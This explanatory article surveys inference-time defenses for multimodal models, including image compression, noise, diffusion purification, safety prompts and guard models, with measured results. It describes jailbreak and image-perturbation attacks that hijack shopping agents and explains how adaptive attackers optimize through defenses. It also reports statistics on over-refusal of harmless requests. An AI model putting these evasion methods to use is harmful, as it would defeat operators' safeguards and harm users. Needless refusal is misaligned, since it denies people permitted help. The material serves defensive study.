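# Inference-Time Defenses for Multimodal Models: Image Purification, Caption Conversion, Safety Prompts and Guard Models

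## How images and sound reach a language model, and where a defense can act

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images, sound or video as well as text. The most common kind is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes text and images. A user can photograph a medicine label and ask about the dose, and a shopping agent built on a VLM can look at a web page and pick a product. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but that training mostly uses text, and a request that a model would refuse as text sometimes gets through when part of it is an image or a recording. Inference-time defenses are measures that an operator adds around a trained model to stop this without retraining it. Some are as simple as recompressing every uploaded image, while others run a second model that checks each request or answer.

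### From pixels to an answer

Suppose someone uploads a square photograph, 896 pixels a side, and types "What is this?" A language model computes with vectors. It splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a fixed table. The photograph has no entry in that table, so a separate network, the vision encoder, turns it into vectors. A small connecting network, the projection, then converts those vectors to the size the language model uses.

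In Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the encoder divides the photograph into a 64-by-64 grid of patches, each 14 pixels square, and produces 4,096 vectors. Averaging neighboring patches reduces these to 256, and a single linear layer projects them, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Qwen3-VL, an open Alibaba model used in many recent experiments on defenses, produces 784 visual tokens for the same picture, by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), which divides height times width by 16 × 16 × 4. Its projection is a two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of encoder features into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The image vectors and the question's embeddings then enter the language model as one sequence, and the model writes its answer one token at a time. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the same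 arrangement for older models such as LLaVA in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*.

An attacker can make finer changes to an image than to text, which matters a great deal for security. Text comes from a finite vocabulary, so an attacker can only swap one token for another. The photograph is about 2.4 million numbers (896 × 896 pixels in three colors), and an attacker can change each one slightly and see how the output changes.

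### Speech: a transcript or audio tokens

Some systems transcribe speech before it reaches the language model. In one pipeline in *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026), a speech recognizer transcribes the recording, a program puts the result after the word "Transcript:" in the prompt, and a text-only model answers. Any text defense can then be applied to the transcript. However, transcripts lose information. *TLive-Omni* (2026), which deals with live shopping broadcasts, lists the speaker's identity and the timing of speech against video among the losses. In the emotion tests of *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (2026), two language models scored 0.05 and 0.09 lower on a transcript than on the audio. The language model also can't start until the transcript is ready.

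Other models take sound in directly. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that converts a recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each frequency is at each moment. An audio encoder then turns the spectrogram into one vector for every 160 milliseconds. The model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) instead replaces the sound with codes from a list of 4,096, at 40 codes a second, so a minute of speech takes 2,400 tokens. The model in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) uses both, because continuous vectors keep fine acoustic detail and intonation, while discrete codes are compact and easier to generate. None of these designs produces a transcript along the way, so an operator who wants to run a text filter on speech has to transcribe it separately.

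### Why safety training on text can fail

The usual explanation is that developers project images into the language model's embedding space but do most of the safety training on text (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025, *OmniSafeBench-MM*), so image vectors may fall outside the regions where the model learned to refuse.

There is decent evidence for this on older models. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, trained linear classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using only the internal activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. The classifiers were about 90% accurate when captions replaced the images and about 65% accurate with the images themselves. A classifier trained on the caption version labeled roughly 70% of the harmful image requests safe. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining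 Modality Gap* (2025) finds that models whose image and text embeddings lie further apart tend to answer harmful prompts more often.

Results for newer models vary widely. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten of them, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. When the typed request was openly harmful, five of the ten refused more than 90% of the time, whatever picture came with it. When the typed words were neutral (a request to list the steps of the activity shown) and the picture supplied the harm, refusal rates ranged from 10% in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93% in Qwen3.5-9B. Models refused harmful *words* drawn as an image more often, between 62% and 100% of the time, presumably because a model that recognizes the letters ends up with something like text.

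Li and colleagues also found that a small set of neurons, on average 88 per model and under 0.01% of the total, accounted for much of the refusal of harmful text. Silencing them cut refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points. For images, they found at most nine such neurons in any model, with no consistent effect. The pattern held in models built as multimodal from the start, so it doesn't seem to be just a by-product of adding an encoder to a finished language model. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, which reliably refuse explicit harmful text but often don't refuse risky combinations of image and text.

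### Two families of image attack

An optimized perturbation is a change to pixel values that the attacker computes with the model's own gradients, the quantities that tell how the output would shift if each pixel moved a little. Jia and colleagues write the search as

$$I' = \arg\min_{I' \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(y_i \mid I', T)$$

Here $T$ is the typed text, $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the outputs the attacker wants, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of permitted images, which depends on the perturbation budget ε, the most any pixel value may change. The attacker looks for the image in $\mathcal{B}$ that makes those outputs most probable. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows eight steps up or down, which people rarely notice. At 64/255 the change is plain to see, though the object usually stays recognizable.

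An attacker may want an output other than dangerous text, such as a particular product choice. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) built web-shop pages with five product cards and perturbed the photo on one wrong card. With no defense, one version of the attack made a shopping agent choose that card on 37 of 60 pages. Here the attacker is a seller and the victim is the user, whereas most work on jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's refusals) assumes the user is the attacker.

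An image render carries the harmful request in its visible content and needs no gradients. FigStep writes the instructions as text in a picture, and HADES uses harmful pictures. Related attacks are more elaborate. CS-DJ scatters the request among distracting sub-images, HIMRD splits it between the picture and the typed text so that each half looks harmless, and MML scrambles it and has the model decode it.

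Most defenses handle only one of the attack families. A good purifier (a step that cleans the image before the model gets it) removes faint pixel patterns but leaves lettering legible; Lin and colleagues treat lost legibility as a flaw. A harmful request written in large letters therefore passes through intact. A filter that looks for harmful content finds none in a perturbed photo of a teapot, so it misses the attack.

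Even within one family, results vary a lot. Jia and colleagues tested 13 defenses applied before or after GPT-4o. AdaShield-S, a safety prompt, cut the success rate of the FigStep attack from 9.67% to 1.27%, but that of MML only from 56.60% to 37.93%. JailGuard, which compares the model's responses to altered copies of an input, cut the success rate of CS-DJ from 23.00% to 3.13%, but that of MML only to 56.13%.

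### What the attacker knows

A black-box attacker can only send requests and see the answers, which is enough to attack with a rendered image. A grey-box attacker knows the protected model but not the defense around it, and can compute perturbations on a private copy. This is realistic whenever the operator has built on open weights, because anyone can download them. An adaptive attacker also knows the defense and designs the attack against it, if possible by optimizing directly through it. Defenses that look strong against the other two attackers often lose much of their effect against this one. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which attacker it was measured against. Even with an adaptive attacker, the figure is only an upper bound on robustness, since a better attack may exist.

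### How to measure a defense

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer or the action the attacker wanted. It depends on the judge's criteria. Jia and colleagues count an answer as a success only if it is harmful, fulfills the request, and is fairly detailed. A looser judge would report a higher rate from the same transcripts.

When a task has right answers, researchers prefer to measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model still gets right under attack. The clean accuracy drop is how much accuracy the defense loses when there is no attack. If a VLM answers 80 of 100 questions correctly from the original photos and 76 from the cleaned ones, the drop is 4 points. Over-refusal means blocking or refusing harmless requests, and *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts partial refusals as well as full ones.

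Attack success rate (ASR) alone is a poor measure of a defense because it doesn't count refusals of ordinary questions. In a hypothetical example, a pharmacy's chatbot receives 100 attacks and 900 ordinary questions in a day. Without a defense, it complies with 40 of the attacks and refuses 18 of the ordinary questions. With a guard model, it complies with 6 attacks and refuses 45 ordinary questions. A third version that refuses everything has the best ASR of the three, zero, but leaves all 900 ordinary questions unanswered.

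*The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attached a blank white image to requests that sounded sensitive but were harmless. On three of four commercial models, refusals rose from 11 or 12% to between 34 and 63%. The same image lowered attack success rate (ASR) on a matching harmful set by 5 to 18 points, so it would look like a defense if ASR were the only measure. This drop also contradicts the claim that images always weaken safety. Refusals of plainly neutral requests hardly changed on three of the four models, so an over-refusal test made up of recipe and travel questions would have missed nearly all of the added refusals.

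Defenses also add delay. The Qwen3.5-Omni report gives a theoretical 235 milliseconds from spoken input to the first sound of the reply, for its smaller version under light load. In tests by Lin and colleagues, purifying a web-shop page once took about one second with a shortened diffusion method and 46 seconds with the full one, and either delay would be too long for a voice assistant.

### Where a defense can act

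A request passes the following places roughly in this order, although an operator will rarely use all of them.

| Place | What happens there | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The pixels | Compression, noise or a diffusion model changes the image before the VLM receives it | Control of the upload; for diffusion, a second model and a graphics processor |
| Altered copies | The VLM answers several changed versions of the input, and a program compares the answers | Several extra calls per request |
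| The image as a whole | A text description replaces it | At least one extra call, to the same VLM or to a captioning model |
| The prompt | An added instruction tells the VLM to check for harm and refuse it | Control of the prompt; a few more tokens |
| Before the VLM | A guard model labels the request safe or unsafe | A second model that accepts images |
| After the VLM | A guard model labels the answer | A second model; text-only is enough for text answers |

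In their basic forms, these methods don't need the VLM's weights, so customers of a hosted model can use them. Some purifiers at the pixel stage are exceptions because they use signals from the VLM's own vision encoder. Purifying can also require more calls to the model. Because the diffusion process is random, Lin and colleagues sometimes had the model answer 20 cleaned copies of one image and took the most common answer. Zou and colleagues correct the VLM's activations while it runs, which requires access to the weights but no retraining. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak defenses for language models, separates defenses that need one pass through the model from those that need repeated rounds, which may be the more useful distinction for an operator who pays per call.

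A guard in front of a VLM needs to accept images, but it is easy to use one that doesn't without noticing. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, sent 100 harmful requests to two text-only guards, which blocked 100 and 81 of them. When they drew the same words as images, with no disguise, neither guard blocked any. A guard that accepts images blocked 99 in both cases. The failure is hard to spot because the VLM may refuse the requests itself. With one VLM behind a text-only guard, 91 of 100 responses were still refusals, all from the VLM. Pixtral-12B is more willing to answer, and image attacks on it succeeded about 60% of the time with either text-only guard or with no guard, but 2% of the time with the guard that accepts images. An operator can detect the failure by counting the guard's own blocks separately, which is easy because the operator knows the fixed message that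 the guard sends.

A text-only guard becomes useful again when placed after the VLM, because the answer is text whatever form the request took. When Jia and colleagues tested defenses against MML, the image-capable GuardReasoner-VL in front of GPT-4o left the attack success rate at 55.60%, while Llama Guard 3 on the answers reduced it to 19.93% and MLLM-Protector to 0.27%. A third output guard, ShieldLM, had almost no effect (56.27%), so placing a guard after the model does not guarantee protection. An output guard also acts only after the operator has spent the compute to generate the answer, and the operator must hold the answer back until the check finishes. For its ChatGPT image generator, OpenAI checks all text and images going in, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

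## Cleaning an image with compression, noise and blur

An optimized perturbation depends on precise pixel values, so a slight change to the image can break it. The simplest defenses make that change with ordinary image processing, which needs no trained model. An operator can save the upload as a JPEG, reduce the number of color levels, add random noise, blur the picture, shrink it and enlarge it again, or black out random pixels. But this processing also damages details the VLM needs, and attackers can prepare for it.

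### What JPEG does to a perturbation

JPEG separates an image into one brightness channel and two color channels, then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. A cosine transform rewrites the 64 pixel values of a block as 64 coefficients. One coefficient gives the block's average level, and the others give the strength of patterns that range from broad gradients to fine checkerboards. The encoder divides each coefficient by a number called the quantization step and rounds the result to a whole number. To show the picture, the decoder multiplies by the step again and reverses the transform. Most of the loss happens in the rounding. A coefficient $c$ with step $q$ comes back as

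$$\hat{c} = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

With a quantization step of 16, a coefficient of 52 gives 52/16 = 3.25, so the encoder stores 3 and the decoder restores 3 × 16 = 48. Compression removes a perturbation that adds 3 to the coefficient, because 55/16 is 3.44 and the encoder still stores 3. But a perturbation that adds 5 gives 57/16 = 3.56, so the encoder stores 4 and the decoder restores 64, which turns the attacker's change of 5 into a change of 16.

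Rounding erases some perturbations and enlarges others. If clean coefficients were spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, the two effects would cancel out on average. With a step of 16, for example, a change of +5 would cross a boundary 5 times in 16 and become +16 each time, for an average change of +5. JPEG helps mainly against perturbations in fine patterns. The coefficients for these patterns are close to zero in most photographs, and the encoder usually gives them larger steps, so small perturbations round to zero. Lower quality settings use larger steps, which erase more of both the perturbation and the real detail.

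The shape of a perturbation matters as well as its size. With a budget of 8/255, a pattern that raises and lowers pixels at random changes each coefficient by about 8. If the attacker instead raises all 64 pixels of a block by 8, only one coefficient changes, but it grows by 64, or four steps in the example. Smooth perturbations can therefore survive compression that destroys grainy ones. Lin and colleagues predicted what share of coefficients JPEG would return to their clean values. This share correlated only weakly with robust accuracy (rank correlations of 0.19 on questions about text in photographs and 0.26 on web-shop pages), so erasure is at best part of the explanation.

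Reducing the number of color levels applies the same rounding directly to pixels. With three bits per channel, only 8 of the 256 levels remain, about 36 apart. If an attacker changes a pixel from 100 to 108, the change disappears because both values round to 109. But if the attacker changes a pixel from 88 to 96, the difference grows from 8 to 36, because 88 rounds to 73 and 96 rounds to 109.

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighborhood, and shrinking an image has a similar effect. Both weaken fine patterns without relying on a rounding threshold, but they also soften small print.

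### How attacks fare

*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) tested several of these transformations on four open models acting as shopping agents. Its attack, PRAC, alters one of five product photos by at most 8/255 to concentrate the model's attention on it. Without the perturbation, the agents picked the same products about 20% of the time, so a defense that lowers the rate to 20% removes the whole effect.

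| Attacker's product chosen (%) | Qwen3-VL | GLM-4.6V | Kimi-VL | EvoCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 19.5 | 21.9 | 20.2 | 21.6 |
| PRAC, no defense | 93.3 | 82.5 | 97.7 | 75.4 |
| Noise, standard deviation 2 levels | 83.5 | 60.5 | 94.9 | 66.2 |
| Noise, 8 levels | 20.6 | 24.4 | 19.3 | 27.8 |
| Light blur (σ = 0.5) | 58.1 | 55.1 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| Stronger blur (σ = 1.0) | 25.1 | 23.6 | 22.3 | 29.8 |
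| JPEG, quality 90 | 26.3 | 24.8 | 28.3 | 32.4 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 21.6 | 22.2 | 19.2 | 27.5 |
| JPEG, quality 75, attack optimized through JPEG | 53.3 | 32.4 | 34.4 | 45.1 |

On Qwen3-VL, JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the attack success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, roughly chance level. When Seip and Hein included a differentiable approximation of JPEG in the attack's optimization, the rate rose to 53.3%, recovering a little under half of the drop. On the other three models, the attack recovered between 17% and 37% of the drop. Compression therefore still helped against an attacker who knew about it, at least in this one attempt. Seip and Hein didn't measure how much the transformations hurt the agents' ordinary work, but they note that it could suffer when an agent has to read small text.

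Jailbreaks show a similar pattern. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) tested an attack on Qwen-VL that succeeded 92% of the time on the original images. JPEG compression at quality 90 reduced the success rate to 6%, a 3 × 3 blur to 9%, and shrinking the image to nine tenths of its size to 10%. With light noise, the rate was still 91%.

These effects are large for such mild processing, but I expect them to overstate the protection if the attacker has any reason to plan for compression.

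Sellers have a reason to make attacks that survive compression, because websites routinely shrink and recompress uploaded photos. Lin and colleagues optimized perturbations of up to 64/255 to survive random compression, rescaling, noise and blur. They then halved each photo's size, saved it as a JPEG at quality 75 and enlarged it again. The attack worked on 37 of 60 pages before this treatment and 31 afterwards, although it was not aimed at any particular defense.

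Compression is also less reliable when the attacker isn't limited to small pixel changes. *DRIFT* (2026) studies an adversarial patch, a small region with freely chosen pixels, used against models that control robots. At JPEG quality 75 or above, the patch still succeeded 75 to 100% of the time on two of four sets of tasks. At about 50 and below, its success rate fell to between 0 and 12% on three of them. An attack optimized through JPEG at quality 50 raised the success rate from 2% to 28.7%. Compression barely weakened the attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which uses a diffusion model and isn't limited to small pixel changes. Even at quality 10, the attack made one robot-control model fail 90% of the time and another 100%, compared with 23% and 14% without an attack. Reducing the number of color levels and adding noise left the failure rates at 98 to 100%.

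### Adding noise, at random or with a direction

Random noise has to be fairly strong to help much. In the shopping tests, noise with a standard deviation of 2 levels barely helped Qwen3-VL, while 8 levels removed nearly all of the effect.

Noise can also make a model less safe. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (about 25 levels) to unattacked images and paired them with prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The share of toxic answers rose from 50.5% to 57.2% in InternVL2-8B and from 34.8% to 44.1% in MiniGPT-4-13B. InternVL2's score on a general usefulness test fell from 59.9 to 54.4. These are older models, but the result is a good reason to check safety as well as accuracy on noisy images before relying on noise as a defense.

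F3, a method from Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, chooses the direction of the noise. It starts from the observation that an attack changes the model's attention to the image, meaning how heavily the first word of the answer draws on each image token. The defender can't see the clean image, but random noise tends to move the attention part of the way back toward the clean pattern. F3 uses that as a rough target:

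1. Add random noise to the incoming image, up to 16/255 per pixel.
2. Run the VLM on the incoming image and on the noisy copy, and record the attention in each case.
3. Compute how each pixel of the incoming image would have to change to bring its attention closer to that of the noisy copy.
4. Change the pixels in that direction, by up to 32/255, with larger changes where the gradient is larger.

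The direction of the change matters a lot. On 1,000 questions about photographs, InstructBLIP scored 75.95 on clean images and 24.88 under attack. Random noise of up to 32/255 raised the attacked score only to 31.34, while F3 with the settings above raised it to 54.74. However, F3 also lowered the clean score by almost 13 points, to 63.26. Limiting the change to 8/255 reduced this loss to about 8 points, but the attacked score then reached only 35.99.

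F3 takes roughly four times as long as answering without a defense. DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, takes roughly fifty times as long but recovered more accuracy. F3 also needs gradients from the VLM, so a customer who reaches a hosted model through an API can't use it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested F3 against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defense. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 60.23 with F3, 43.08 with random resizing and padding, and 33.02 with JPEG. The F3 score was higher than the 54.92 it kept against an attacker who did not know about the defense, probably because the adaptive attack had a budget of 8/255 instead of 16/255. The two scores therefore can't be compared. The adaptive attack also ran for only 20 steps instead of the usual 100, to save computing time. F3 looks better than JPEG under the same attack, but a longer attack might well lower its score. All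 of these tests measure wrong answers to ordinary questions, not jailbreaks.

### Random masking with a vote

A patch attack is confined to one region of an image, and blacking out some of that region's pixels often disables it. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this in a defense called SmoothVLM. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so SmoothVLM makes several copies of the image and blacks out a random 5 to 20% of the pixels in each. The VLM generates an answer for each copy, and a second language model checks whether each answer shows the attack's effect. SmoothVLM then returns a random answer from the majority group.

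Voting magnifies whatever advantage masking gives. If each copy escapes the attack with probability $\alpha$, the chance that at least half of $N$ copies escape is

$$\sum_{N/2 \,\le\, k \,\le\, N} \frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}\;(1-\alpha)^{N-k}\,\alpha^{k}$$

With nine copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, this comes to 98%. With $\alpha = 0.4$ it is only 27%, worse than using a single masked copy. The vote helps only if masking a single copy defeats the attack more than half the time.

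In Sun and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, SmoothVLM with ten copies of each image cut the success rate of adversarial patches from 100% on the undefended models to below 5%. When they optimized patches against the random masking itself, the attacks mostly failed because the optimization didn't converge. They caution that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to small perturbations spread over the whole image.

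The judge in these tests compared each answer with the output the attacker wanted, which an operator wouldn't know. A deployed version would need another test, such as a guard model or a check for disagreement among the answers, and that test's mistakes would add to the error rate. Using ten copies also requires ten VLM calls, plus the calls to the judge.

### Why readable words get through

At any usable strength, these transformations leave large lettering legible, so they don't stop attacks that render text as an image. *FigStep* (2023), which introduced the attack of that name, tested very heavy noise, with a standard deviation of 100 levels. The attack's success rate stayed at 92% on LLaVA and fell from 90% to 86% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 76% on CogVLM. Large black letters on a white background are still easy to read through that much noise. With the same noise, each model answered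 one or two fewer of thirty ordinary questions correctly.

Stronger processing would eventually make the letters unreadable, but it would do the same to the text in receipts, road signs and screenshots. The attacker can also use a larger font to keep the letters readable.

Compression isn't a useful warning sign either. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) examined CS-DJ, the attack that scatters a request among distracting pictures. Neither file size after JPEG compression nor the variety of pixel values reliably separated the attack's tiles from harmless photos of the same size. Layout does seem to matter, since two versions of a CS-DJ image with different padding and borders had success rates 19 points apart on Gemma-3-4B. Resizing or padding might therefore change how well such an attack works, but that result doesn't suggest that either would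 reliably weaken it.

### Choosing a setting

An operator should first test each strength of a transformation on clean data. This involves collecting harmless images that resemble the real traffic, including ones with small text, and running the VLM on them at each strength. The operator then decides how many points of accuracy the service can lose and discards every setting that loses more. Only the remaining settings need testing against attacks. Starting with attacks tends to favor the harshest setting, because badly degrading an image removes most of the perturbation along with most of the image's other content.

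Lin and colleagues compared settings in this way on 200 clean web-shop pages. They tried JPEG qualities from 10 to 95, two to seven bits per color channel, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 to 32 levels. Allowing a loss of at most 3 points of clean accuracy, they chose JPEG at quality 60, three bits per channel, and noise of 8 levels. Against 64/255 perturbations built to survive web processing, the best of these three settings kept 40% robust accuracy. JPEG at quality 10 kept 68.3% but lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points. A diffusion purifier had higher robust accuracy than either and stayed within the 3-point limit.

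Three percentage points on 200 pages is only six pages, so a sweep this size can't distinguish settings that differ by a point or two. Running every setting on the same images helps because the operator can then count the individual answers that changed.

The later attack test has to include perturbations trained against the chosen cleaning strength. On photographs with text, JPEG compression at quality 20 kept robust accuracy at 66.9% against attacks trained to survive qualities from 60 to 95. When Lin and colleagues added an attack trained on qualities from 10 to 95, robust accuracy with a differentiable version of the same setting fell from 70.6% to 58.5%.

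## Cleaning an image with a diffusion model

JPEG compression and blur apply the same arithmetic to every picture. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, has learned from a large collection of images what pictures usually look like. A purifier can use this to clean an image. It first adds random noise to mask the attacker's pattern, and the diffusion model then removes the noise and fills in plausible detail.

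Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced this method as DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) to protect image classifiers. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes it as the standard diffusion-based defense for images, though attackers have since broken it by optimizing through the whole purification process.

### Adding noise and taking it away

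To train a diffusion model, developers add a known amount of random noise to a clean image and teach a network to estimate that noise from the noisy copy. They repeat this at every noise level, from faint grain to pure static. To generate a new picture, a program starts from static and runs the network many times, removing a little noise at each step.

Purification starts partway through that process, from a real image with some noise on it. DiffPure rescales the pixel values to run from −1 to 1 and mixes the image $x$ with noise $z$, a separate random number for each value, with a standard deviation of 1:

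$$x(t) = \sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\,z$$

The noise level $t$ runs from 0, which leaves the image alone, to 1, which leaves almost pure noise. A schedule $\beta(t)$ sets how fast the image fades. In the usual schedule β rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 20, which gives

$$\alpha(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds\right) = \exp(-0.1\,t - 9.95\,t^2)$$

At $t = 0.1$, α is about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast. Relative to the faded image, the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels out of 255.

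The reverse process then runs from $t$ back to 0 in small steps:

$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,[\,x + 2\,s_\theta(x,t)\,]\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar{w}$$

Time runs backwards, so $dt$ is negative. Each step restores a little of the lost contrast and moves the image along $s_\theta$, the network's estimate of the direction toward more probable images. The last term adds a little fresh noise. Nie and colleagues also tried a reverse process without this noise, and accuracy under an adaptive attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, although accuracy on clean images was slightly higher.

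A perturbation of 8 levels on a single pixel is practically undetectable under noise of 43 levels, so the denoiser is unlikely to restore it. But noise averages out over an area. Across a block of 8 × 8 pixels, the average noise is only about 5 levels, so a perturbation that brightens the whole block by 8 levels would still be detectable, and the denoiser may well keep it as ordinary shading. Large letters survive for the same reason. Nie and colleagues list a related limit, which is that DiffPure can't defend against attacks that change an image's colors.

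### How much noise to add

Too little noise leaves the attack effective, while too much destroys image content that the denoiser then has to fill in, and it may do so incorrectly. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise always brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones, but this remains true until both are pure static with no picture left, so the right noise level has to be found by experiment.

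Many of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Raising the noise level $t$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.0% to 89.0% and raised accuracy under one adaptive attack from 77.4% to 81.4%. As $t$ grew, clean accuracy fell steadily, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. Accuracy under attack peaked at $t = 0.075$ for attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and at $t = 0.15$ for an attack that shifts pixels instead of recoloring them. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore can't tell which noise level is best.

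The best noise level also depends on the question asked about the image. For portraits attacked at 16/255, Nie and colleagues used levels of 0.4 and 0.5, which would ruin most photographs. Going from 0.4 to 0.5 hardly changed a classifier's accuracy at detecting eyeglasses in clean portraits (93.9% and 93.8%), but its accuracy at detecting smiles, a subtler feature, fell from 89.8% to 87.6%.

| Noise level $t$ | Image contrast kept | Noise relative to image (levels) | Where researchers used it |
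|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99% | 22 | Jailbreak tests on VLMs, by Wang and colleagues |
| 0.1 | 95% | 43 | CIFAR-10 |
| 0.15 | 89% | 66 | ImageNet, larger photographs in 1,000 classes |
| 0.4 | 44% | 259 | Portraits |
| 0.5 | 28% | 435 | Portraits |

The contrast and noise columns follow from the formula above.

The quality of the denoising steps matters less than the amount of noise. *Purify++* (Zhang, Luo and Zhang, 2023) compared a simple method of computing the reverse process with a more accurate one, using 25 steps for each. The simple method was far worse at generating images from scratch, with an error score of 22.4 against 3.7, but the two were nearly equal at purification, with 88.0% and 88.1% accuracy under attack. The researchers attribute this to purification starting from an image with only light noise, which leaves less room for errors to build up.

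DiffPure's denoiser is trained without attacked images, which is a large part of its appeal because an operator can download one and use it against perturbations nobody has studied yet. *CoDefend* (2025) instead trains the denoiser on pairs of attacked and original images. That should help against attacks like those in the training pairs, but the operator has to choose which attacks to include.

### The purified image is not the original

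It is tempting to think of purification as restoring the image that the attacker started from. Nie and colleagues offer a bound on the distance between the purified image $\hat{x}$ and the clean one:

$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma} - 1}\;C_1 + \gamma\,C_2, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $C_1$ depends mainly on the number of pixels, and $C_2$ limits how strongly the network can pull. The bound is smallest at $t = 0$, where it equals the size of the perturbation because purification has not yet changed the image. The bound limits the damage that purification can do but gives no reason to expect an improvement. For a 224 × 224 image with every value changed by 8 levels, the perturbation has a length of about 24, while the second term alone is about 285 at $t = 0.15$.

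In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that purifying attacked CIFAR-10 images moved them further from the originals. The average distance from the originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it, and a measure of visible similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.80.

Liu and Wei found two effects that help explain why the classifier recovers. First, when they purified many slightly different versions of one image with the same random numbers, the results were almost identical, and the spread of the versions shrank from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. An attacker who can move the input only slightly can then move the output even less. Second, when they used fresh random numbers each time, copies of one image spread out to a radius of 3.28, which makes it hard for an attacker to compute a useful direction in which to change the image. Only the first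 effect gives lasting protection, and tests in which the attacker knows the defense are needed to determine how much of the measured robustness comes from each.

After diffusion cleaning, a VLM receives an image with a new error in place of the attacker's perturbation. This error isn't designed to manipulate the model, but it can still blur small print or, as plain noise can, make some models less safe.

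### DiffCAP: adding noise until the embedding settles

With a fixed noise level, lightly and heavily attacked images get the same amount of noise. DiffCAP, from Fu and colleagues, chooses a level for each image by monitoring its embedding, the vector that an image encoder produces from it. The default encoder is a small version of CLIP, a widely used model that places images and text in one vector space, so the method doesn't need access to the protected VLM.

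1. Compute the embedding of the incoming image.
2. Add a small amount of noise, raising $t$ by 0.01, and compute the embedding again.
3. Compare the two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold, return to step 2. Otherwise stop and run the denoiser.

The idea is that an optimized perturbation gives the image an unnatural embedding, and the first few additions of noise move the embedding away from it. Once adding more noise barely changes the embedding, the perturbation has probably stopped working.

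To set the threshold, an operator needs about 100 pairs of clean and attacked images. The calibration program adds noise to both images in each pair, step by step, and records how similar each embedding is to the one from the previous step. At first the attacked images give different similarities from the clean ones. When the two sets of similarities look like samples from one distribution, the program stops and uses the clean images' average as the threshold. Fu and colleagues got 0.96. The threshold changed little with the number of pairs or the choice of encoder, and was 0.95 for a set of color photographs and 0.97 for line sketches. Using 0.97 instead of 0.95 on the photographs lowered accuracy under attack only from 69.2% to 66.7%.

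The right threshold depends on the size of the noise steps. Two images that differ by only a little noise have similar embeddings whether or not the attack survives, so a program that uses smaller steps with the same threshold may stop too early.

The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B against a grey-box attacker. JPEG-DL is a trainable form of JPEG compression. The caption score measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

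| Task and attack | No defense | JPEG-DL | DiffPure | DiffCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, clean | 115.5 | 113.3 | 106.5 | 120.4 |
| Captions, 4/255 | 3.1 | 77.2 | 105.0 | 116.9 |
| Captions, 16/255 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 100.0 | 109.7 |
| Questions about photos, clean | 74.5 | 68.8 | 67.3 | 70.3 |
| Questions about photos, 4/255 | 0.0 | 45.8 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Questions about text in photos, clean | 37.1 | 34.6 | 20.9 | 28.3 |
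| Questions about text in photos, 4/255 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 28.9 |

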